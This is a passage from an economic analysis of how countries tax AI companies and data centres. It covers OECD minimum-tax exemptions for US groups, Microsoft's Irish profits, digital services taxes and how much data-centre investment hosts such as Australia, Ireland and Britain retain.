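| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates | Exempt |

The exemptions come from an agreement the OECD announced on 5 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces them to a June 2025 deal in which the G7 countries accepted that US law already taxed companies' domestic and foreign profits adequately. Without them, other countries could also have taxed American groups on lightly taxed profits inside the United States.

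The exemption covers financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026 and leaves US groups subject to domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). They remain under the full minimum-tax rules for 2024 and 2025 (Grant Thornton). Each country also has to bring its own law or guidance into line (RSM). The European Union has confirmed that the exemption applies under its minimum-tax rules (Fenwick, *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals*, 2026). When the agreement came out, the United States was the only country with this status, and Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expected domestic top-up taxes to become the main way of enforcing the minimum.

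In the earlier example, the customers' country gains nothing from the minimum tax. Its own rate is already 25%, and the tax doesn't move any profit there. The question is who taxes the other 26.3. If the group has an American parent, the result from 2026 depends on where it reports that profit:

| Where the group reports the 26.3 | Tax collected there | Further US tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, as export profit | 3.7 | None | 3.7 |
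| A country with no corporate tax | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| A country with a 15% minimum | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| The customers' country | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 |

(The table treats the 26.3 as the group's only foreign profit and assumes that the United States gives credit for the foreign tax.)

A tax haven that introduces the 15% minimum gains 3.9, while the company's total bill rises by only 0.6. The other 3.3 would otherwise have gone to the US Treasury. Havens therefore have good reason to adopt the tax and little reason to fear that it will drive American companies away. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. Ireland expects its top-up tax to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer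 next year* (2026).

The minimum tax still allows countries to compete for data centres. Before calculating the top-up, each group can exclude from its profit a percentage of its local wage bill and of the value of its local buildings and equipment. The percentage for buildings and equipment is 7.4% in 2026 and falls to 5% by 2033. If the data centre in the example has 100 of equipment, the group can exclude 7.4 of profit. Its two local companies earn only 3.7, so the host could charge them no corporate tax without triggering a top-up. Full expensing does not normally trigger one either, because the rules treat tax postponed through faster depreciation as already paid.

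### Microsoft and Ireland

Microsoft is the clearest case of an AI builder with large profits in a lower-tax country. *Ireland, AI and Microsoft’s Vanishing Tax Bill*, by the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, calculates that the company saved almost $3.5 billion in tax in its latest financial year by reporting profits in Ireland. According to the paper, Microsoft also paid more cash tax to Ireland than to the US federal government.

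Both figures agree with Microsoft's annual report. Ireland's lower tax rate reduced the company's tax by $4.30 billion, which is the figure Gardner uses, and other Irish items added $0.81 billion, leaving a net reduction of $3.49 billion (Microsoft, 2026).

The $4.30 billion saving seems to assume Ireland's ordinary tax rate of 12.5%. Microsoft's Irish operations centre earned 81% of the company's foreign profit, or about $50.5 billion, and taxing that amount at 12.5% instead of 21% saves $4.3 billion. At the 15% that Ireland now charges large groups, the saving would be about $3.0 billion. Microsoft doesn't break down the $0.81 billion, but some of it is presumably the top-up tax, so FACT Coalition's net figure is the better estimate.

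The saving doesn't take account of US tax on foreign profit. Microsoft lists $5.1 billion of that tax and $9.2 billion of credits for foreign taxes, but the credits also cover taxes that other countries withheld. All the cross-border items in the note together reduce Microsoft's tax by $4.1 billion compared with a 21% rate, including $0.6 billion from the deduction for exports. The remaining $3.5 billion is almost the same as FACT Coalition's figure.

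The comparison of cash taxes is accurate but easy to misread. Microsoft paid $6.50 billion to Ireland and $6.25 billion to the US federal government, although its US profit was about twice its Irish profit. This makes it look as if the company had moved most of its profit to Ireland. Its accounts for three years suggest another explanation:

| Year to June | US profit | Foreign profit | Irish centre's share of foreign profit | US federal tax on the year's profit | Foreign tax on the year's profit |
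|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $62.9 billion | $44.9 billion | 83% | $12.2 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2025 | $69.2 billion | $54.4 billion | 81% | $14.1 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 2026 | $103.6 billion | $62.3 billion | 81% | $2.5 billion | $12.6 billion |

(The tax columns leave out postponed tax and can differ from cash payments in the same year.)

The Irish centre's share of foreign profit hardly changed, while Microsoft's US federal tax fell by $11.6 billion, mostly because of investment deductions. If Microsoft had paid the federal government the extra $12.0 billion it postponed through depreciation (a little of which is state or foreign tax), its federal payment would have been about $18 billion, almost three times the Irish amount. The federal tax also fell because Microsoft postponed tax on an accounting gain on its stake in OpenAI, according to its accounts for the nine months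 to March 2026.

Unlike the postponed tax, most of the tax on profit that stays in Ireland will never reach the US Treasury. The Treasury's loss could also be larger than the company's saving. If Microsoft had reported the Irish $50.5 billion in the United States and all of it had qualified as export profit, the federal tax at that year's rate of about 13% would have been $6.6 billion. Microsoft's total bill would have been much the same, but the United States would have collected the money instead of Ireland. (The net gain would be smaller, because the United States may already collect something on the Irish profit.)

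Whether so much profit belongs in Ireland is disputed. Gardner cites a separate Microsoft disclosure under EU rules, which shows that Ireland had 38% of the company's worldwide income in 2025 but only 3% of its employees. The US tax authority, the IRS, is seeking another $28.9 billion from Microsoft for 2004–2013, plus penalties and interest, mainly because of the company's transfer prices. Microsoft is contesting the claim, and the IRS is still auditing 2014–2017. At that pace, the division of today's AI profits may not be settled until the 2040s.

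### Whether profits have returned to the United States

Some profits returned to the United States after a 2017 reform cut the US corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and introduced the first versions of the present rules on foreign profit and exports. The economists Javier Garcia-Bernardo, Petr Janský and Gabriel Zucman found that the share of profits American multinationals reported abroad then fell by three to five percentage points. A few companies that moved their software and patents back to the United States accounted for much of the change. About half of the multinationals' foreign profits were in tax havens in 2020, the same proportion as before the reform.

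The AI builders report very different shares of their profit in the United States. Amazon reported roughly 92% of its 2025 profit there. Google pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Microsoft's foreign profit made up 42% of its total in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The fall in 2026 isn't good evidence that profits are returning to the United States, because the gain on OpenAI probably raised the US figure.

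It is too early to measure the effect of the 2026 changes. Companies whose tax year is the calendar year won't publish their first full accounts under the new rules until early 2027. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its latest report still uses the old rules.

The new rates give companies less reason to hold software abroad. Profit from foreign customers is now taxed at about 14% in the United States and 15% in Ireland, so an American company starting afresh would save nothing by choosing Ireland. But moving existing software can itself trigger tax, and companies may not trust Congress to keep the 14% rate. If profits do return to the United States, this will affect other countries too. *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Speck, 2026) introduces work by Dyrda, Hong and two co-authors, who use company data from the 2017 reform to model how multinationals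 spread one country's tax changes to others.

FACT Coalition worries that the United States could lose tax revenue from AI twice, first through investment deductions and later because companies can easily move software profits abroad. The deductions already appear in company accounts. The later loss is a forecast, and it is less likely than it was in 2017 because the gap between tax rates is narrower, though companies would still pay slightly less tax in a low-tax country without a 15% minimum. Clausing's *The future of US international corporate tax reform* proposes a stronger US corporate tax that fits better with possible international action.

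### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax lets a country tax a foreign company's sales to local users without having to show where the profit belongs. The UK version charges 2% of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, according to TaxWatch, a British research group. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from UK users.

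The UK tax excludes cloud services, so it doesn't cover the rental of AI chips or most sales of AI models to businesses. It probably doesn't cover paid chatbot subscriptions either, unless the tax authority treats the chatbot as a search engine. Advertising beside AI-written answers in an ordinary search engine should fall within it. The tax therefore applies to AI mainly where AI supports an older advertising or retail business.

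If a country extended such a tax to all AI services, it would collect 2 on the 100 of sales in the earlier example, over twice the 0.9 it gets from corporate tax. But a tax on revenue falls hardest on companies with thin margins. It would take 2 of the group's 30 in profit, but half the profit of a company with a 4% margin. The UK therefore lets companies with low margins or losses calculate the tax differently. Companies may also pass the tax on to customers. After the UK tax began, Google and Amazon added charges of about 2% for British advertisers and sellers.

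The United States says these taxes discriminate against its companies. TaxWatch found that seven of the 25 groups that paid the UK tax in 2023/24 had their headquarters outside the United States, which weakens the claim that only American companies pay. But American companies may still pay most of the money. In the tax's first year, five groups paid 90% of it, and commentators generally assumed that all five were American.

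In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that the tariff would override existing trade deals. The Supreme Court had struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, so it is uncertain whether he could impose this one. But TaxWatch lists Canada, India and New Zealand among the countries that have cancelled their digital services taxes under American pressure. For a country that exports a lot to the United States, even a small chance of such a tariff could outweigh the tax revenue from AI.

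### Dividing profit by sales

The 2021 agreement also included a plan to give part of the largest multinationals' profit to the countries where their customers are. Windfall Trust, which wants a higher global tax on AI companies, says countries would divide 25% of a group's profit above a 10% margin according to where its revenue came from.

In the example, the group earns 30 on sales of 100.

- Profit above the 10% margin is 30 − 10 = 20.
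- A quarter of that is 5, all of which goes to the customers' country because all the sales were there.
- At 25%, the country collects another 1.25, which raises its total from 0.9 to about 2.2.

Windfall Trust suggests gradually raising the 25% share to as much as 50% if AI concentrates profits in a few companies. At 50%, the country in the example would collect about 3.4, compared with 7.5 if countries divided the whole profit by sales. Windfall Trust says a larger share would leave total tax unchanged, but that is true only if all the countries have the same tax rate. For example, moving 5 of profit from a country with a 15% rate to one with a 25% rate raises total tax by 0.5.

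Dividing a company's profit between countries in proportion to its sales in each has an advantage over current rules, because companies can move patents much more easily than customers. It also improves on digital services taxes, because a company without profits owes nothing. But if an AI lab had high sales and no profit, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, its customers' countries would have no profit to tax. A country with many data centres and few customers could lose revenue, because the location of servers doesn't count in the formula.

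The plan has stalled, mainly because of American opposition, but work on a narrower part of it continues. *US path to amount B adoption* (Chung, 2026), an article sponsored by the accounting firm Deloitte, discusses how the United States might adopt the OECD's simplified method for setting the margins of local distributors. That method covers physical goods, so it wouldn't settle the margin of a company that sells AI services.

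Governments still want a wider agreement and have asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that, in separate talks at the United Nations, some countries want a new tax convention to require its members to renegotiate their existing treaties. Renegotiation could eventually change the rules on permanent establishments, but a treaty with the United States can change only if the United States agrees.

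## What countries that host data centres keep

A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre can tax its profit, and also gains from what the company pays local builders, landowners, power companies and technicians. In Australia, these payments come to only about A$10–15 of every A$100 that a hyperscaler spends on building and equipping a data centre. A finished data centre can add a lot to GDP, but residents receive little of that as income. Ireland collects far more tax from American technology companies than Australia does, mainly because the companies keep software and patents in Ireland.

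### Where A$100 of Australian spending goes

The best-known estimate for Australia is in QOSHE's *For every $100 in data centres, $80 leaves Australia almost immediately* (2026), a copy of a Sydney Morning Herald article. It uses analysis by the consulting firm Alpha Matica to divide the cost of a data centre that a hyperscaler builds and fills itself:

- Imported servers, chips and networking equipment: A$70–75
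- Imported power, cooling and backup equipment: A$12–15
- Land, concrete, electricians and project management in Australia: A$10–15

The two imported items add up to A$82–90, so slightly more leaves the country than the headline suggests.

Some companies build only the facility and lease it to tenants, who bring their own servers. For these companies, Morgan Stanley estimates in the same article that A$45–55 of every A$100 stays in Australia. The share is higher mostly because the A$100 covers the facility but not the servers.

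Suppose a complete data centre in Australia costs A$100, of which A$72 pays for imported servers, A$14 for imported power and cooling equipment, and A$14 for local work and land. Australia receives the same A$14 whether a hyperscaler pays for everything or another company builds the facility and its tenant imports the servers. However, the local share of spending is 14% for the hyperscaler and 50% for the company that builds only the facility, because that company spends just A$28.

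Leasing helps if Australians own the landlord, because the profit on the building then goes to them. But a company founded in Australia may now have foreign owners. In 2024, a group led by the American investment firm Blackstone agreed to buy AirTrunk, one of the largest operators.

Even the A$14 somewhat overstates the gain. Land existed before the data centre, so buying it adds nothing to GDP, although the seller may get a better price. Some of the electricians would have had other work anyway.

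### Investment growth and GDP growth

CommBank's *Australia's data centre boom* (2026) forecasts that companies will spend about A$150 billion on Australian data centres by 2030. Announced projects would add around 6 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, roughly four times what was operating at the end of 2025. CommBank estimates that the investment will add six percentage points to real business investment growth in 2026, but only 0.2 points to GDP growth.

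Both figures can be right. If business investment is 12% of GDP, six points of investment growth add 6 × 12% = 0.72 points to GDP growth before imports are subtracted. Imports must offset a little over 70% of that to leave 0.2 points. This share is lower than Alpha Matica's figures imply, perhaps because builders finish the local work before the servers arrive.

Other sources agree that most of the money leaves the host country. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Spotlight* (2026) notes that a matching rise in imports reduced the effect of the investment surge on GDP. Livewire Markets' *Australia's Data Centre Boom (the Counterview)* advises investors to discount announced spending by about 80% when estimating its effect on domestic growth.

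According to a much more optimistic industry estimate in fbtech.co.nz's *Australia At Critical Inflection Point To Unlock Digital Infrastructure* (2026), another 2.5 GW of capacity by 2030 could bring A$100 billion of activity within Australia, from construction and energy infrastructure. But CommBank puts the full cost of all 6 GW at around A$220 billion, or about A$37 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 2.5 GW would cost A$92 billion, including the imported servers. The A$100 billion is plausible only if it includes a great deal of spending on power supply or knock-on effects in other industries.

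### What residents receive from a running data centre

The local data-centre company in the earlier transfer-pricing example has yearly costs of 40 and earns an 8% margin on them. Suppose these figures are in millions of Australian dollars and the costs consist of A$25 million of depreciation, A$13 million of electricity and other purchases, and A$2 million of wages. Australia taxes the profit at 30%.

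| Step | A$ million a year |
|---|---|
| Payment from the foreign parent | 43.2 |
| Minus electricity and other purchases | −13.0 |
| **Added to GDP** | **30.2** |
| Minus depreciation | −25.0 |
| **Added to net domestic product** | **5.2** |
| Minus the foreign owner's profit after tax | −2.2 |
| **Added to national income** | **3.0** |

National income rises by A$3 million, made up of A$2 million in wages and about A$1 million in tax. This is a tenth of the rise in GDP. Most of the difference is depreciation, and the owner will spend much of that money on new imported servers.

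The table leaves out the gains to Australian suppliers. Part of the A$13 million becomes wages and profits at power companies and maintenance firms. Residents are better off by that amount only if the suppliers would not have sold the same power and labour to someone else.

fbtech.co.nz forecasts that the new data centres will bring A$10 billion of economic activity a year once they open. If that figure measures value added, residents might receive only a small part of it.

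### Jobs

Australia's data-centre sector employs about 11,500 people, according to the e61 Institute, an economic research group cited by QOSHE. CommBank counts 162 operational data centres, an average of about 70 workers each. New AI sites will be much larger than the existing ones, only three of which exceed 100 megawatts, but staff numbers don't rise in proportion to the number of servers.

In a report paid for by Google, Deloitte forecasts an average of 14,300 additional jobs if Australia becomes a regional centre for digital infrastructure. If those jobs depend on the A$52 billion of extra investment in Deloitte's most ambitious scenario, each job requires about A$3.6 million of investment.

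Deloitte also estimates that every dollar of domestic construction generates roughly three dollars of activity in the wider economy. At that rate, the A$14 of local spending in the earlier example would generate A$42. A multiplier this large is more believable when many builders are out of work, but CommBank economist Lucinda Jerogin expects it to be hard to find enough trades workers, materials, land and electricity for all the projects.

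### Google's tax and revenue

Google paid A$92.6 million in Australian income tax in 2022, or 1.1% of its A$8.4 billion gross revenue in the country. This ratio is a poor measure of whether a company has paid enough tax, although people often cite it in arguments about tax avoidance.

A supermarket that sells A$100 of food and has costs of A$97 makes a A$3 profit, so at a 30% tax rate it owes A$0.90. It pays the full rate even though its tax is less than 1% of revenue.

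Google's profit margins are much higher than a supermarket's. At a 25% margin, A$8.4 billion of revenue would produce A$2.1 billion of profit and, at the 30% tax rate, A$630 million of tax. The tax Google actually paid corresponds to about A$309 million of taxable profit. Payments to related companies abroad can explain a gap of this kind. Whether those payments are too high depends on what the foreign companies contribute, which the ratio of tax to revenue doesn't measure.

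The ratio of tax to revenue also depends on how revenue is defined. Startup Daily's *The ATO said it has ‘issues with the tech sector’* reports tax-office figures for 2022–23 showing that Google Australia paid A$124 million in tax on A$2 billion of income, or about 6%. This smaller income figure probably leaves out many sales that Google's foreign companies made to Australians.

Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising. Australia would have much the same claim to tax it if Google had no servers there.

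### Tax from Australian data centres

Newer data cover the data-centre companies themselves. Four large operators paid no income tax in 2024–25, according to Information Age's *The data centre giants paying no tax in Australia* (2026):

| Company | Income | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data-centre company | A$2.3 billion | 0 |
| CDC | A$1.5 billion | 0 |
| NextDC | A$461 million | 0 |
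| AirTrunk | A$282 million | 0 |

The Microsoft and NextDC figures are probably total income, although Information Age calls them taxable income. At a 30% tax rate, taxable income of A$2.3 billion would normally produce a tax bill of A$690 million.

A company can pay no tax without having avoided any. Political Gadgets' *Companies that paid no tax in 2024-25* uses the tax office's data to list 1,149 large companies that paid none, and 961 of them had no taxable income left after deductions and earlier losses. A fast-growing data-centre company has a lot of depreciation and interest to deduct. Australia now limits deductions for debt to 30% of a measure of earnings, which may bring some tax forward.

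Microsoft's data-centre company also paid no tax in 2022–23, when its income was A$1.1 billion. The Australian tax office's acting deputy commissioner, Michelle Sams, said the office looks closely at data centres to check that tax "reflects the economic activity that's happening in Australia".

Even without deductions that postpone its tax, the company might not owe much. With an 8% margin on its costs, A$2.3 billion of income would include about A$170 million of profit, on which the tax would be A$51 million. Large companies in Australia paid A$87.5 billion of income tax that year, including A$10.6 billion from oil and gas, according to *Share of large companies paying income tax reaches record high* (Leigh and Mulino, 2026). Data centres would have to become far more profitable in Australia to matter as much to the budget as mining or gas.

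In November 2026 Australia also began publishing reports that cover all of a multinational's companies in each country. According to figures from these reports in Novaknown's *How US Giants Move Australian Profits to Tax Havens* (2026), Microsoft's Australian companies made US$504.5 million of profit on US$7.63 billion of revenue and paid 24.3% of the profit in tax, or about US$123 million. The main reason for the thin margin seems to be Microsoft Australia's payments to other parts of the group. In 2021 Microsoft Australia had over A$5 billion of revenue and bought more than A$3.4 billion of goods and services from related companies.

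The first batch has 382 reports. They come mainly from groups whose financial year ends in June, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *New transparency milestone makes large business tax data public* (2026). Reports from groups with a December year-end, such as Google and Amazon, come later. Leigh and Mulino (2026), two government ministers, caution in *World-leading tax transparency puts multinational profits in the spotlight* that a company can legally report large profits in a country where it has few staff. The law may also become stricter in practice. In *Why big tech will hate the Australian tax office's latest ruling*, Sadiq (2026) expects a new approach by the tax office to raise significantly more tax from large technology companies.

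### Why Ireland collects so much more

Ireland's corporation tax receipts rose from €4.6 billion in 2014 to €28.1 billion in 2024, or from 11% of tax revenue to 29%. (The 2024 figures exclude a one-off payment that followed a European court ruling on Apple.) *More revenue and more concentration* (Cronin, 2025), a paper for Ireland's budget watchdog, gives two main reasons. Technology and manufacturing multinationals made larger profits worldwide, and many moved intellectual property to Ireland after international tax rules changed in 2015. The country's stock of research and development assets, mostly intellectual property, grew from €34 billion in 2014 to €338 billion in 2023.

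Ireland also has many data centres, but Microsoft's accounts suggest that they are not the source of this revenue. The group's Irish companies paid $5.6 billion in tax in its 2024 financial year, $5 billion of it from Microsoft Ireland Research, which licenses technology to the rest of the group, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft Irish dividends top $41bn* (2025).

Microsoft also reports very little profit from its data-centre companies in the Netherlands, Austria and Australia. The European figures below come from Microsoft's *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information* for the year to June 2025.

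| Country | Profit before tax | Profit per $100 of revenue | Income tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | $47.1 billion | $24.0 | $5,585 million |
| Australia | $0.50 billion | $6.6 | $123 million |
| Netherlands | $0.31 billion | $5.0 | $105 million |
| Austria | $0.08 billion | $5.8 | $14 million |

These figures cover sales and other work as well as data centres. If hosting servers were enough to attract profit, the other three countries should have much more of it. Microsoft paid $6.3 billion of income tax in the European Union that year, according to *Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, a response by Bullwinkel, one of the company's lawyers. Ireland received 89% of it.

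Ireland's tax receipts also kept rising after its grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. This is weaker evidence, because existing sites continued to expand.

The revenue depends on very few companies. Cronin cites an estimate that three groups paid 38% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2023, or roughly a tenth of its total tax revenue. The ten largest paid 56% of corporation tax. Microsoft paid $6.5 billion in the year to June 2026, or €5.7 billion according to The Currency. That equals a fifth of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024.

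A company can move a patent much more easily than a data centre, and a change in American tax or trade policy could give it a reason to move the patent. Cronin therefore advises the government to save more of this money and not to spend it on permanent commitments. Ireland also benefits from jobs at American multinationals, which employ around 220,000 people there. Those workers' wages stay in the country even when the profits leave.

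Foreign profits and intellectual property also distort Ireland's GDP. Its statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion, and in recent years that measure has been well under two-thirds of GDP. Australia could have a similar but smaller gap if foreign-owned data centres become a large part of its economy.

### Testing an investment announcement in Britain

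The British government promotes data centres through AI Growth Zones, which offer help with planning permission and grid connections. Not all of the money companies announce for such projects becomes local income or tax revenue.

Suppose a foreign company promises to spend £10 billion on British data centres. If the money divides as it does in Australia, £1–1.5 billion goes to local firms and landowners. A rough estimate of the corporation tax uses the same 8% margin as before:

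- Servers cost £7.2 billion and last six years, so depreciation is £1.2 billion a year.
- The rest costs £2.8 billion and lasts 20 years, which adds £0.14 billion.
- Electricity, staff and maintenance cost about £0.4 billion.
- An 8% margin on this total of £1.74 billion is £139 million, and 25% tax on that is about £35 million a year.

The £35 million is about 0.35% of the announced investment. Britain also lets companies deduct the cost of much new equipment immediately, so the Treasury could wait years for the first payment. Local property tax and income tax on wages would bring in more. The digital services tax, which raised £808 million in 2024–25 according to TaxWatch, doesn't apply to hosting.

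Promised job numbers need the same kind of test. Construction may employ thousands of people for a few years, but the permanent workforce could be closer to the Australian average of 70 per data centre, or a few times that for very large sites.

### The case for hosting

Supporters of data centres expect the biggest gains to come from the businesses that use them. Deloitte estimates that data centres could add up to A$134 billion to Australia's GDP over 25 years, mostly by raising productivity. That averages A$5.4 billion a year, or around 0.2% of the country's current GDP. The estimate is modest enough to be plausible, but Australian firms could get much of the gain by using servers abroad.

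The Australian Bureau of Statistics expects any broad productivity gain to depend on how far other industries adopt AI and cloud computing, because the data-centre industry employs few people.

Bullwinkel argues that tax is only one measure of what Microsoft contributes, and points to its local partners. A 2024 study by the research firm IDC found that partners providing services earn $8.45 for every $1 of Microsoft revenue. Most of that work is installing and adapting software for customers, which local firms could do wherever the servers were.

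Australia would earn much less from a dollar of computing exports than from a dollar of exports it produced mainly at home, because most of the price of computing pays for imported chips. Some Australian executives see computing as a new export. Daniel Roberts, whose company Iren runs facilities for Microsoft, compares it to refining renewable energy into a more valuable product. That comparison overstates the role of energy. In the earlier example of a rack that earns $1.98 million a year, electricity costs around $100,000, or 5% of the rent, and the share is smaller at higher rents.

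Security of supply is a better argument for hosting data centres. If computing becomes scarce, a country without them may have to pay more for it or wait. Casey Flint, chief of staff at the AI start-up ReflectionAI, worries that Australia could send its data, capital and talent abroad and then buy back computing at a premium. But having a data centre in Australia doesn't by itself guarantee Australians access to computing, because a foreign owner can rent all of it to foreign customers.

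Hosting data centres also gives a country only partial control over data. Keeping medical or government records in the country makes it easier to apply local privacy law, but a 2018 US law allows American authorities to demand data controlled by American companies that run servers abroad. A government that wants full control needs a domestic operator or must hold the encryption keys itself.

Data centres share the network's fixed costs and can also help finance new power plants, since a long-term contract with one can help a wind or solar developer borrow money. The risk is that demand grows faster than supply. Data centres use about 2% of Australia's grid electricity, and the market operator expects that share to reach 6% by 2030 and 12% by 2050. QOSHE reports that wholesale prices in New South Wales could be about 26% higher by 2035 if renewable generation doesn't grow to match. If wholesale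 energy makes up a third of a household's bill, that would raise the bill by almost 9%.

### Conditions that governments can attach

These conditions most often concern electricity. Ireland requires large new data centres to provide generation or storage that can match their demand, which adds to the power supply but makes the centres more expensive to build. Ohio makes them pay for most of the grid capacity they reserve, which protects other customers from paying for capacity that goes unused.

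Buying renewable energy is a weaker commitment. Australian data centres offset 70% of their electricity use this way, according to industry research in IT Brief Australia. Some of these purchases are certificates for power generated at other times, so a data centre can offset its yearly use and still add to demand on a windless evening.

A government could also ask for computing capacity. A data centre with 1,000 of the $3 million racks in the earlier examples might pay the host country about $14 million a year in corporate tax. Free use of ten of those racks, or 1% of the capacity, would be worth $19.8 million a year at the low rent of $1.98 million each. Universities and hospitals could use them even if the owner reported no taxable profit. The capacity would be worth much less if the government had nobody ready to use it, or if the owner supplied its oldest chips.

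How much a government can ask for depends on where else companies could build. Google has told the Australian government that it needs clearer policies before going ahead with a A$20 billion commitment, and warned that "capital is mobile". The threat to build elsewhere is more credible for data centres that can serve customers from almost anywhere, and less credible where a country has spare grid connections that are hard to find in other countries.

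Some countries use tax breaks to compete for data centres. International Tax Review's *Mixed interest in expanding tax incentives for data centres* reports that worries about the environment and about creating a taxable presence are slowing investment despite the incentives. Tax holidays are also expensive relative to what the host keeps. In the Australian example, residents gain A$3 million a year from the data centre, and a full exemption from corporate tax would cut that by about a third.
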